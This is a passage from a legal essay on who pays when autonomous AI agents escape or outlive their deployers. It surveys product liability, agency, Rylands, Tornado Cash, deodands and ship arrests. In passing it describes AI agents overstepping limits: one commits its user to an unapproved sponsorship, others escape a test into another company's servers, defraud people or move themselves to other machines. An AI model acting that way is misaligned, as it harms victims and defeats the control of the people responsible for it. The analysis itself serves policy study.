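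The difficulties are deciding what counts as a product and what counts as a defect. US law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the whole line is unsafe. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. For a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which comes close to proving negligence. Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A claimant could then win without showing that the developer was careless, and it would be no defense that the developer's methods were as good as anyone's.

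These rules are aimed at businesses that supply products to others. Someone who builds an agent and runs it for their own profit has not supplied it to anyone, so a claimant may have to pursue the company that supplied the model instead.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Axios expects the new directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. It defines software as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If the evidence is very technical, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose it and in some cases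 can presume the defect or the causal link.

A manufacturer's control over its product matters more under the new directive than under the old one. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could generally defend itself by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the product went into circulation. That defence made more sense for products like ladders than for software, which companies keep changing after they sell it. Under the new rules, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates or upgrades, either itself or through someone else. During that time, the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

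A developer that cuts off its own ability to update an agent gains some protection, because courts will judge the agent's safety as of the moment it left the developer's control, and the developer has no duty to patch it afterwards. But the developer remains liable for every defect present at that moment. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for that behaviour. The preamble guides judges but does not bind them. It would support an argument that an agent built to run for years with no means of correction was already defective when it left the developer's control.

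A surviving agent can cause harm long after its release. Under the directive, the right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period, and the preamble says that an AI system's continuous learning can count as one.

The directive's biggest weakness here is the narrow range of losses it covers. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but excludes property used solely for business, data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it. An agent that has to earn money to keep running seems most likely to hurt people by defrauding them, breaking contracts or breaking into company servers, and the directive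 would rarely help with any of these.

### The law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An employer is the principal of its employees, and has to pay for wrongs they commit in the course of the job even if the employer was not at fault. If courts treated AI agents the same way, claimants would not need to prove that the deployer was careless.

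This ground is also the weakest once control ends. An employer is usually not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", the term judges have used since the 1830s for a departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck applied this rule to HAL, the spaceship computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He argued that HAL may have stopped being anyone's agent when it defied its instructions. If he is right, a deployer's liability would end just when the agent became dangerous. The doctrine would also fail when the deployer has died, because a principal's death generally ends an agent's authority.

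Less dramatic departures are harder to classify. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent was doing the job he had given it, but that job did not include spending that money. Yao would check the log of the exchange to see whether the agent ever asked him to approve the sponsorship. For agents whose actions no longer have any connection to what their user approved, Yao combines the frolic rule with strict product liability, which would shift liability from the user towards the developer.

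American law does not treat software as an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This probably helps claimants. They lose the automatic liability that employers bear for employees, but a deployer cannot easily argue that an instrument was acting for its own purposes. In California, that argument also looks very much like the one AB316 forbids.

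### Dangerous things that escape

Some old rules make people pay for an escape even if they took every precaution. The best known comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case about a mill owner who had a reservoir built on his land. The water broke through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself, because he had relied on contractors and did not know about the shafts. Mr Justice Blackburn said in 1866 that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it gets out "must keep it in at his peril", and the House of Lords agreed two years later.

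Losing control is no defence to a *Rylands* claim, because the claim arises from that loss of control. Selling the land may not be a defence either. In *T & E Industries v. Safety Light* (1991), a company had dumped radium waste on a factory site before 1926 and sold the site in 1943. The New Jersey Supreme Court held the company's successor strictly liable to a business that had bought the land in 1974, because the danger came from what the company had done there, regardless of who owned the land later.

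The rules on wild animals are even closer to the case of an abandoned agent. At common law, a captured wild animal that escapes and regains its natural freedom generally stops being anyone's property. Its former owner can still be liable under England's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault. Someone who stops owning or possessing the animal remains its keeper until another person takes over. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and nobody catches it, the zoo's owner remains liable for the damage it does.

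Someone could be liable for an agent even if a court accepted that nobody owns it because nobody controls it, an argument deployers might borrow from the Tornado Cash case. The 1971 act separates liability from ownership, and a legislature could copy its rule for AI in one sentence, making the last deployer liable until someone else takes charge. US common law has traditionally allowed an exception to liability for an animal native to the area that returns to the wild. A developer might use that exception to argue that releasing one more copy of a model adds little danger if thousands of similar copies are already in circulation.

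But existing law is a long way from such a rule. English judges have confined *Rylands* to extraordinary uses of land that damage a neighbour's property, and since 1994 they have required the kind of damage to be foreseeable. Australia's highest court abolished it as a separate rule that same year. US courts instead ask whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, a label they tend to reserve for activities like blasting, which few people do and which remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful. Running an AI agent is already common, so Calo's doubt about strict liability seems right for ordinary agents. There is a better case for treating the deliberate release of an unstoppable agent as abnormally dangerous, because few people do it and care afterwards can't reduce the risk.

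### What courts did with authors of unstoppable code

No court has decided a claim about an abandoned AI agent. The closest cases concern people who wrote smart contracts and then could not stop strangers from misusing them.

The harshest ruling came from the Netherlands, where the Court of East Brabant (2024) convicted Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three main developers, of habitual money laundering on 14 May 2024. It sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The charge covered 535,809 ether from 36 thefts, worth about $1.2 billion. The court thought the total criminal ether was nearer $2.2 billion, almost 30% of everything deposited.

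Pertsev's lawyers said that he had no influence over contracts that ran by themselves. The court said this presented him as a "powerless and helpless third party" and rejected it. It reasoned that Tornado Cash itself did the concealing whenever a user withdrew stolen money, so the service was more than a tool for the user. It then attributed those acts to the three developers, who had designed, built and operationalized the service. The contracts were autonomous and unchangeable because the developers had wanted them to be. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in".

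The ceremony in which the developers gave up control helped to free the code from sanctions in the Fifth Circuit, but in the Netherlands it counted against one of the people who took part.

The court found that handing Tornado Cash's governance to a DAO in December 2020 did not shift responsibility away from Pertsev, because the DAO had no power over the pools. It also doubted that the team had handed over much. The three developers and a few investors received 30% of the voting tokens, the team kept supplying most of the ideas and code, and Pertsev's tokens gave him a financial interest in people using the service.

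The conviction still required intent, but under Dutch law it was enough that Pertsev knew of a significant chance that the ether was stolen and accepted that risk. He had discussed the thefts in group chats, and police forces and victims had written to ask for help. The developers added a tool that let users prove where their money came from, but thieves could choose not to use it. They also blocked sanctioned addresses on the website, though Pertsev admitted knowing that hackers would get round this. Peters & Peters' *If Craig David made court cases* (2024), a comment by a London law firm, suggests that the ruling may be a one-off that depended on the founders' accumulated conduct.

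Two days after the judgment, the Dutch lawyer Judith de Boer criticized the court's reasoning in Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024). She wrote that only people and legal entities can commit crimes, and that a car does not cause an accident without a driver. Tornado Cash does nothing until a human deposits money. She also asked what Pertsev could have done at the time of the transactions, given that nobody could stop the system. Her first objection is a good one for Tornado Cash but would be weaker for an AI agent, which can pick a victim without any human telling it to. On the second, the court had said that Pertsev should have thought of this earlier and that he could have stopped promoting the service.

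De Boer went on to represent Pertsev, who was out on bail by February 2025, according to DL News' *Alexey Pertsev's lawyer says 'decentralised nature' of Tornado Cash should reverse his conviction*. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* gives an attendee's account of a preliminary hearing, at which Pertsev's lawyers challenged the tracing of the stolen funds and asked for better evidence that criminals had used the website. This matters because the developers could change the website but not the pools. The appeal is still pending, and the DeFi Education Fund says the court has not announced a hearing date.

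His colleague Roman Storm has had a less clear result in New York. On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Foley &amp; Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* notes that the jurors could not agree on the more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) recounts the defence's arguments that software with lawful and unlawful uses is no more criminal in itself than a hammer, and that Storm had tried to put safeguards in place. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, and she has yet to rule. A retrial on the undecided charges is due in April 2027. The licensing conviction reveals little about responsibility for what unstoppable code does. The undecided money laundering charge is much closer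 to Pertsev's.

People who sued over their losses have had less success than prosecutors. Nessa Risley and other investors bought scam tokens on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. They could not identify the issuers, so they sued the company that built the exchange, its founder and some of its investors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc.*, in August 2023. According to CryptoSlate, she wrote that the plaintiffs were "looking for a scapegoat" because the real wrongdoers were unidentifiable. In February 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims, saying it "defies logic" to hold the person who wrote a smart contract liable for someone else's misuse of it, but it told Failla to consider the state-law claims.

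She dismissed those too on 2 March 2026, and the investors may not file them again. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims Against Creators* explains why. Liability for helping a fraud requires actual knowledge of it, and general warnings about scam tokens did not show that the company knew about these particular tokens. It also requires substantial assistance, which is more than "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist". The claim that the company had unjustly profited failed because the investors did not allege that it had collected any fees during the relevant period.

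These outcomes can be reconciled because Pertsev knew about particular thefts and kept working on the service, while the Uniswap investors could not show that the company knew about the particular frauds. Both cases involved human criminals. If an agent escapes and steals from someone on its own, the deployer has no third party to blame, and *Risley* offers much less protection. The Dutch reasoning is also limited, because the court relied on Tornado Cash working as its makers had designed it, whereas an agent that escapes is doing something its makers tried to prevent. A court could still blame them for leaving out the means to stop it, but it would usually be hard to say that they had accepted the result.

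No victim received money from any of these rulings. The Dutch court refused to return Pertsev's Porsche and about 1.9 million euros in cryptocurrency, a tiny fraction of the $1.2 billion he was charged with laundering.

### Anonymous and dead deployers

The argument that somebody launched the agent helps a claimant only if the claimant can find out who did. Courts can order server companies and exchanges to identify a customer, but some sellers, such as the Conway Cloud marketplace, never ask customers for a name. The *Risley* investors had a blockchain record of every transaction but still did not know whom to sue. Claimants who sue the nearest identifiable company instead have to prove that the company itself did something wrong.

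In theory, someone harmed by an agent can sometimes still bring a claim after its deployer has died. An English statute of 1934 covers wrongful acts that cause damage only after the wrongdoer's death, and treats the claim as if it had existed before they died. The claimant can sue the estate and can sometimes recover assets that have already passed to the heirs. But the heirs owe no more than they inherited, and time limits apply, so the statute helps little if the agent first does damage many years after the death.

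### What a dissolved company still owes

Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a corporation can still sue and be sued for three years after it dissolves, or longer if the state's Court of Chancery allows it. In a 2013 case about asbestos victims, the Delaware Supreme Court held that even after this period, a court can appoint a receiver to deal with claims against a dissolved company that still has property, such as unused insurance policies. A forgotten cryptocurrency wallet that belonged to the company might also count as property, but the receiver would need its private key to move the funds.

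Delaware also requires a dissolving company, before it pays out what is left to its shareholders, to make reasonable provision for claims that have not yet arisen but that, on the facts it knows, are likely to arise within ten years. A company that shuts down knowing its agent is still running would struggle to argue that it had nothing to provide for. Directors who follow the rules are not personally liable to the dissolved company's claimants, which gives them a reason to switch the agent off or set money aside.

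If the company has already paid everything out, the claimant can pursue the shareholders. Each owes at most their proportionate share of the claim or the amount they received in the dissolution, whichever is less. Suppose a company dissolves with $100,000 and pays $50,000 to each of two equal shareholders, and a year later its agent causes a $300,000 loss. Each shareholder's share of the claim is $150,000, but neither owes more than the $50,000 they received, so the claimant collects at most $100,000. If the company used an optional court procedure to determine how much to set aside, the shareholders owe nothing on lawsuits that begin after the three years are up.

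In England, a court can restore a dissolved company to the register, and the company is then treated as if it had never been dissolved. Claimants normally have to apply within six years of the dissolution, but there is no time limit if the purpose is to claim damages for personal injury. Restoration gives claimants a company to sue but doesn't provide any money to pay them, so it is mainly useful if the company had insurance or left assets.

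An engineer or founder who was personally careless in releasing the agent can also be liable, even if the company is gone, because limited liability generally does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. If the owners stripped the company of its assets to avoid paying creditors, courts can order them to return the money, generally within a few years of the transfer.

### Open models and unforeseeable harm

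When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safety training and launch an agent. If an unknown person does this and the agent causes a loss, the developer is often the only identifiable party, as Uniswap's developer was. It may well make the same argument, that it built a general-purpose tool and knew nothing of this use. The claimant would reply that misuse was foreseeable and that the developer could not recall the weights after publishing them. Several businesses may also be involved. Axios describes a company that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's machines and harms another company, and leaves open which of them should pay.

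The EU directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer later builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteers who wrote it. This is sensible if the manufacturer is a known company, but victims have nobody to claim from if an anonymous hobbyist turns the free software into an agent and sells nothing.

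The last gap is unforeseeable harm, which may go uncompensated even when the defendant is known and wealthy. Negligence does not cover harm of a kind that no reasonable person could have foreseen. English law puts the same limit on *Rylands*, and AB 316 still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under the EU directive, manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. In the United States, even the rule on wild animals has usually covered only the dangers typical of the species.

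The size of this gap depends on how broadly judges describe the harm, and the gap is shrinking. Before July 2026, a developer could have argued that an agent breaking out of a test and into another company's servers was a speculative risk, but no developer can argue that now. An agent that runs for years after launch can still do harm that nobody had thought of when its deployer could last make decisions about it, and under most of these rules the person harmed would bear the loss.

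## Deodands: when English law made the object pay

A negligence claim fails if nobody was careless or if nobody could have foreseen the harm. For centuries, when an animal or object caused a sudden death, English law made its owner forfeit it or pay its value, even if the owner was blameless and could not have foreseen the death. Lawyers called the forfeited thing a deodand, from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God". Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, after juries had begun using it against railway companies.

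### The inquest

After a sudden death, a local official called the coroner held an inquest with a jury. The jurors decided how the person had died. If they blamed a thing, they named it and put a price on it, and an officer such as the sheriff had to account for that sum. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, quotes the record for William Bonefaunt, a medieval Londoner who stood drunk and naked at the top of a stair to relieve himself and fell to his death. The jury valued the stair at 6d. (A shilling, written s, was 12 pence, written d, and a pound was 20 shillings.)

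The Crown was supposed to spend the proceeds on charity. *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler 2020) describes the king's almoner distributing the money for the good of everyone's souls, including the dead person's. Lord Campbell, who led the campaign for abolition, told the House of Lords in 1845 that the money had once paid for masses to shorten the victim's time in purgatory. In the same speech, recorded in the parliamentary record Hansard, he explained that the owner's conduct mattered little, since he would forfeit his own sword even if another man took it without permission and killed someone with it.

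Kings also granted away the right to collect deodands in particular places, so the money often went to a bishop, a lord of the manor or a town. This gave local officials a reason to find deodands. In 1313 a French merchant's servant drowned in a river at night with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt, and the Bishop of Ely's officers declared the money a deodand. The merchant complained to the king, who had it returned and promised the bishop compensation. Butler thinks the officers simply wanted the money, since coins had not made the man lose his footing. (One of her readers replied that £50 in silver was heavy enough to drown anybody.)

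Historians disagree about whether an owner could choose to pay the valuation and keep the thing. Some owners tried to keep the thing without paying. In 1285 the Earl of Lincoln fled with a horse worth 40 marks, or nearly £27, after a jury had declared it a deodand. The king pardoned him but made him pay the 40 marks and a fine. In 1367 a storm overturned a ship on the Thames and drowned a passenger. The owner had apparently sailed away before the jury valued the ship at 20s, so the Crown could collect only if its officers found him.

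### Moving and still objects

Medieval law had no full written definition of a deodand. The only rule found in both the legal treatises and the inquest records is that the thing had to have "moved to the death". In Campbell's example, if a man climbed onto a parked waggon and fell off the wheel, only the wheel was forfeit. If the waggon was moving, the owner lost the waggon, the horses and the load.

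Applied strictly, the rule could take a great deal of property. *All the Lizards Stand and Say “Yes, Yes, Yes”* (Pervukhin, 2003) describes a Hampstead case in which a cart overturned while passing a loaded wagon and threw its passenger under the wagon's wheels. The jury took both vehicles, their loads and all the horses. But when a rider drowned while fording a river, the horse was not a deodand because the water had killed him. Anything fixed to land was exempt, so a door that fell on someone stayed with the house. Church bells were exempt because a priest had consecrated them. Ships were also exempt at sea, though not in fresh water.

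Juries used the rule to spare their neighbours by blaming objects of little or no value. In 1377 a fulling mill killed a man in Buckinghamshire, and the jury blamed only one moving part, worth 3s, so the miller kept the rest of the mill. In 1386 a ten-year-old boy had a seizure on a ship at Boston in Lincolnshire, fell, and hit his head on the rocks below. The jury blamed the rocks and valued them at 4d. When a dung heap on a London wharf collapsed and tipped a man into the Thames, the jury blamed the bottom of the heap, which was worth nothing.

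Juries could also be harsh. In 1336 a drunken sailor slipped from a rope while climbing down a mast, and the jury valued the rope at 10s, half the value the 1367 jury gave a whole ship. Butler wonders whether the jurors meant to punish the shipmaster for poor supervision. In Bedford in 1272 a workman climbed a church belfry, went after two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury declared his ladder a deodand, although it had not moved and he had already left it. According to the record, the local prior was also fined for taking the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury was punishing the prior for his part in the death.

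Kirton-Darling relies on a 2005 study by Anna Pervukhin, who argues that juries made most of deodand law and that legal writers then tried to find principles in the juries' decisions. One supposed rule held that a motionless object was not forfeited if the victim was under 14. Pervukhin thinks a Tudor writer invented this rule by accident after noticing that juries rarely named a deodand when a child died. Most of those children had died at home, and the jurors probably did not want to fine the parents.

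Shipowners had the strongest complaint. The House of Commons told the king in 1381 that the rule made men reluctant to build ships, and in 1399 that a shortage of flat-bottomed boats on the Thames was raising food prices in London. In one case, men in a small boat ran onto the anchor cable of a German merchant ship at night and drowned. Officials seized the ship and its cargo, although the crew had not known the men were there. Parliament ruled that the ship should be released. The king preferred to forgive individual owners rather than give up the rule.

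### The railway deodands

Deodands seem to have become rarer after the Middle Ages, although Kirton-Darling cites research that found valuable ones in eighteenth-century Yorkshire. The railways brought them back into the news. The first known railway deodand came in April 1833, after a train of three sand wagons killed a girl called Jane Hazell. The jury charged £2 for one wagon and its sand.

In 1841 a law magazine reported that deodands had risen during the previous year to £500, £800 and then £2,000. A jury charged the Stockton & Darlington Railway £1,400 after another death. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train hit a landslip at Sonning. The company had put the third-class passengers in coaches near the engine, and heavy goods wagons crushed them. Nine people died, according to Kirton-Darling. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and set a deodand of £1,000, or £1,100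 in another account.

The historian Harry Smith has argued that juries had little choice, because a moving train was plainly a deodand and nobody could pretend it was cheap. Kirton-Darling replies that the jury in Jane Hazell's case had managed to pick out a single wagon. The sums also support him, since figures like £1,000 and £2,000 look more like fines than valuations of rolling stock. Some juries explained their purpose. After Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage crashed into a silversmith's shop and its driver died of his injuries, the jury added a deodand to its verdict of accidental death. According to The Spectator, it did so to show disapproval of such carriages on common roads.

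Juries turned to the deodand because families had no other legal remedy. A person injured by a careless coach or railway company could sue, but the right to sue ended if the victim died. Campbell gave the example of a father whose son fell from a coach through the owner's negligence. The father could claim if the boy broke a limb, but not if the boy died on the spot.

The companies fought deodands, and almost always sent a lawyer and at least one director to the inquest. The Spectator reported that a juror in an 1840 Eastern Counties Railway case said he had heard the company did not intend to pay a shilling. Companies that challenged large deodands in the Court of Queen's Bench usually won. They had a good legal argument, because deodands were for accidents, while gross negligence that killed someone was manslaughter and called for a criminal charge against the person responsible. If a jury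 recorded gross negligence to justify a large deodand, the judges could therefore strike the deodand out.

A jury under Thomas Wakley, a doctor, MP and coroner for Middlesex, imposed a deodand of £2,000 on the London and Birmingham Railway because it had kept on an employee with a record of serious misconduct, whose carelessness then caused an accident. The Queen's Bench rejected the verdict. According to Hansard, Wakley told the Commons in July 1846 that his solicitors had drafted it, the Attorney General had revised it, and a leading barrister had said that "it would hold water".

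### Where the money went, and why Parliament ended it

Even a valid deodand did not belong to the victim's family. After Sonning, *The Times* reported that the friends of the dead would get £100 each, and some of them wrote to the local lord of the manor to ask for it. He replied in the paper that he doubted whether the money would be his to give. Great Western's accounts show no payment to him, although the company paid hospital bills for the injured.

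Families did sometimes benefit, though this depended on somebody's goodwill. In 1825 two London widows received the deodands for their husbands' deaths, £50 for a coach and horses and £10 for a cask of ginger. In 1833 a jury apparently got a shipowner to support a widow by threatening him with a deodand. After the stuntman Robert Cocking died when his parachute failed in 1837, the Treasury granted the parachute to a fund for his widow, who never collected it.

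Campbell therefore brought in two bills, one to abolish deodands and one to let families sue. He had said in 1845 that he would not support the first without the second, because railway directors and coach owners would otherwise have nothing to make them careful. According to Hansard, Lord Denman, the chief justice, made the same point in May 1846, calling deodands the only security left against reckless killing. Railway companies clearly stood to gain from abolition, and historians give their lobbying much of the credit for it. But the companies also stood to gain from stopping families from suing, and Hansard reports that Campbell warned the Lords in April 1846 that a single company could muster eighty votes against him in the Commons.

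Hansard's *House Of Commons* record for 11 August 1846 contains the last debate. One MP complained that the Crown would lose £700 or £800 a year. James Stuart-Wortley wanted a committee to reconsider the matter, arguing that the deodand was a cheap and quick way to get something for the poor. The Attorney General replied that it based compensation on the value of the object and ignored the injury. He added that the lords of manors would demand compensation if Parliament redirected the money to families, but not if it simply abolished the deodand. Wortley lost by 51 votes to 6.

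The act abolishing deodands became law on 18 August 1846, and the first Fatal Accidents Act followed eight days later. According to Hansard, Campbell expected juries to award families enough to teach careless companies "a proper lesson". Many families found the new claim hard to use. They had to prove negligence and financial loss and claim through the dead person's estate, and judges treated workers as having accepted the dangers of their jobs. Passengers' families did better. Every family's claim now depended on finding a person or company at fault, which was no obstacle when the defendant was a railway with an office and directors, but is a serious one when an AI agent's deployer has disappeared.

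### Noxal surrender

Roman law also centered the claim on the thing that did the harm, but the victim benefited. Under the Twelve Tables, a code of about 451 BC, the owner of an animal that caused damage had to pay for the damage or hand over the animal, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The same rule covered wrongs by slaves and by children in their father's power.

If an ox worth 10 coins did 30 coins' worth of damage, the owner could give up the ox and owe nothing more. If the damage came to 4 coins, the owner would pay and keep the ox. An owner could therefore lose no more than the damage or the value of the animal, whichever was smaller.

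Roman jurists explained this as a fair limit on what owners had to pay. Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Common Law* (1881), thought they had the history backwards. He argued that the victim was originally entitled to revenge on the slave or animal, and that payment came later as a way for the owner to buy it back. His best evidence is that Roman victims sued whoever owned the animal or slave at the time of the lawsuit, because that person could hand it over. Under a rule about fault, they would have sued whoever was in charge when the harm happened.

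For an agent that changes hands, this is a useful rule. An heir, a buyer or a bankruptcy official who took over the agent would take over the claim as well, and could settle it by giving up the agent and its wallet. It works badly for an agent that escapes. Holmes notes that the owner of a wild animal stopped being liable as soon as it got away, because it then had no owner. (England's 1971 statute on dangerous animals does the opposite and keeps the last keeper liable.)

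### What was the deodand for?

*Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* reports that historians disagree about whether the English rule was an Anglo-Saxon custom, a Greek and Roman inheritance or an expression of natural law. They also disagree about its purpose.

The oldest explanation is religious. Ancient Athens had a special court for objects and animals that had killed people, and it cast the guilty ones out of its territory. Exodus requires the stoning of an ox that gores someone to death. Holmes traced such practices to revenge, along with a wish to atone for the death. The legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman gives a more sociological explanation, in which a community recovers from a shocking death by agreeing on a culprit and expelling it. This fits the animal trials of continental Europe fairly well. In 1621, the law professors of Leipzig ordered that a cow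 that had killed a woman be put to death and buried in a remote spot. Pervukhin suggests that such trials, though serious, also resembled play in their strict rules and their pretence of treating an animal as a defendant.

The English inquest is harder to explain this way. Kirton-Darling points out that nobody put the object on trial or destroyed it, and that an owner who paid could sometimes keep it. A community that wanted to get rid of an accursed object would be unlikely to allow that.

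Revenue better explains how kings and their grantees behaved. Officials seized the wool and cheese on a cart as well as the cart, and the Crown ignored repeated petitions from Parliament. But revenue does not explain why juries kept the valuations low and often blamed a worthless object.

The third view treats the deodand as a primitive accident law. Smith thought it was slowly turning into a system of compensation, and another historian, Teresa Sutton, thinks it quite possible that it began as one. This view fits the juries of the 1830s and 1840s best, though the Bedford ladder suggests that some much earlier juries had similar ideas. Campbell called the juries' use of the deodand a perversion of the law, and as a matter of doctrine he was right.

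These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different people: priests, kings and jurors, who could all use a rule that nobody had properly defined. Holmes observed that old rules often remain in force after their original reasons are gone and people find new reasons for them, and by 1846 people had found several for the deodand.

### A deodand for AI agents

In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey point out that courts try to compensate the victim, punish and deter the wrongdoer, and order people to stop, and that all of this becomes difficult when a robot did the harm. A deodand avoids some of this difficulty because a court would only have to decide whether the agent caused the harm and what the agent was worth. It would not have to decide whether the deployer was careless, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, or what the software "intended". It would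 not even have to identify the owner, just as a medieval jury could value a cart without knowing whose it was. These questions defeat an ordinary claim when an anonymous deployer released the agent years ago.

The old rule would need changes before it helped anyone. It applied only to deaths, and agents seem more likely to cause financial losses. It also didn't pay the victim. In the earlier example, an agent causes a $300,000 loss and has $400,000 in its wallet. Under a traditional deodand, the state would take the agent and the wallet, leaving the victim worse off because the only money worth pursuing would be gone. A modern statute could pay the victim first. Victorian MPs had to worry about the lords of manors, who owned the right to deodands, but nobody owns such a right over AI agents.

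The Attorney General's other objection, that an object's value is no measure of the harm it does, is harder to answer. A £2 wagonload of sand killed Jane Hazell, and an agent with $50 in its wallet could destroy a company's records. A statute could stop the victim from collecting more than the loss, but it could not add money to a wallet that held too little to cover it.

Deciding what counts as the object is also a problem. Juries could choose between a wheel, a cart, and a cart with its horses and load. With an agent, the object could be the running program, the model's weights, the wallet or the server. The server probably belongs to a hosting company that knew nothing about the harm, much like the German ship whose anchor cable drowned the men in the boat. If the weights count, a developer could lose a model worth billions because one customer's copy caused harm. Courts would surely look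 for something smaller, as the jury did with the mill.

The smallest thing a court could forfeit is the single copy of the agent that did the harm, but this would achieve very little. When a medieval owner forfeited a vicious horse, he lost the horse and the village was safer. But anyone with another copy of an agent's files can start it again, with the same faults. If the developer has published the weights, a copy costs nothing to download, so an honest jury would have to value it at little or nothing. Removing the danger would mean finding and deleting every copy, which is closer to a product recall than to a forfeiture.

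A finding against an object also doesn't bring it into court. When the Earl of Lincoln rode off, the king could still make him pay, because everyone knew who he was. If an agent has no known owner, there is nobody to fine, and the agent may be able to move itself to another machine. Forfeiture also gives people a reason not to report accidents. Butler retells a miracle story in which an oxcart crushed a couple's son and they hid his body in bed because they feared losing the cart and oxen. A deployer might be just as reluctant to report an accident if it expected to lose a valuable agent by doing so.

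The idea works reasonably well only for the agent's wallet. Copying a wallet's key does not copy the coins, and once a court has moved them the agent can no longer spend them. A rule that let victims claim against the wallet, up to the amount of their loss, would apply regardless of fault or ownership, as the deodand did, but would avoid the worst of what Parliament objected to. Such a rule would be closer to the lawsuits that courts still hear against ships and seized property than to a deodand.

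## Suing the asset itself: ships, forfeiture and ownerless property

When a crew's negligence causes their ship to sink another, the victim can sue the crew's ship itself. The lawsuit names the ship as the defendant, a court officer seizes it, and if nobody pays, the court sells it and compensates the victim from the proceeds. Lawyers call this an action in rem, a lawsuit against property. An ordinary lawsuit, against a person or organisation, is an action in personam. Governments use a similar procedure, civil forfeiture, to take property connected with crime, including billions of dollars in cryptocurrency so far.

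Both procedures can go ahead without finding the owner, which makes them attractive if an agent's deployer has died or disappeared. They also cover financial losses, whereas the deodand applied only to deaths.

### How a claim against a ship works

The claim begins as a maritime lien, a right to payment out of the value of a particular ship. Collisions, unpaid crew wages and salvage (rescuing a ship or its cargo) all create maritime liens, as do unpaid bills for fuel and repairs in US law. A collision lien arises as soon as the collision happens, and the victim does not have to register it or take possession of the ship.

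To use the lien in a US court, the claimant files a complaint against the ship and asks the court to arrest it. A judge checks the papers, and a US marshal takes custody of the ship. The marshal can do this only within the court's district, so claimants often have to wait for a ship to reach port. An idle ship loses money, so its owner usually frees it quickly by providing security, such as an insurer's guarantee, which the claimant can then collect from.

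If the owner doesn't get the ship released, the claimant has to publish a notice inviting anyone with an interest in the ship to come forward. Judges traditionally treated the arrest itself as notice to the whole world, because they assumed that sensible owners have someone watching their ships. The court's decision therefore binds people who never took part in the case. A buyer at the court's sale gets the ship free of all earlier liens and mortgages, and the old creditors claim against the sale money instead.

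That money often doesn't cover everyone, so the law ranks the claims. Suppose a ship sells for $1 million. The costs of keeping and selling it, say $50,000, are paid first. Under US law, the crew and the collision victim then rank ahead of a bank with a mortgage on the ship. If the crew are owed $100,000 and the victim $600,000, both collect in full, and a bank owed $500,000 gets the remaining $250,000. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the bank would usually be paid first from the property it had lent against, and the accident victim would share whatever was left with other creditors.

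The ship's value also tends to cap what victims can collect. Congress limited shipowners' liability in 1851, and the US Supreme Court applied the limit to collisions in *Norwich Company v. Wright*. Owners who neither took part in the fault nor knew of it owe no more than their interest in the ship and the payment due for the voyage.

### Owners who had done nothing wrong

In *The Palmyra* (1827), the US Supreme Court held that the government could confiscate a ship for piracy even if no court had convicted anyone of a crime. An American warship had captured the Palmyra, an armed brig, on suspicion of piracy. The brig's crew had plundered two other ships. It carried a Spanish licence to attack enemy shipping, but the licence described a smaller ship with a different captain. Justice Joseph Story wrote that "the offence is attached primarily to the thing", so a case against a ship does not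 depend on any criminal case against a person. The brig's claimants still got it back, because the judges could not agree on whether the facts justified taking it.

The owners in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844) were less lucky. Their brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage. Its captain, Joseph Nunez, began chasing and firing at other ships, sometimes to check his clock against theirs and once to demand lamp oil he did not need. His men made a Portuguese captain pay $20 for the shot Nunez had fired at him. Nunez's crew reported him to the American consul in Brazil, and a US warship seized the brig.

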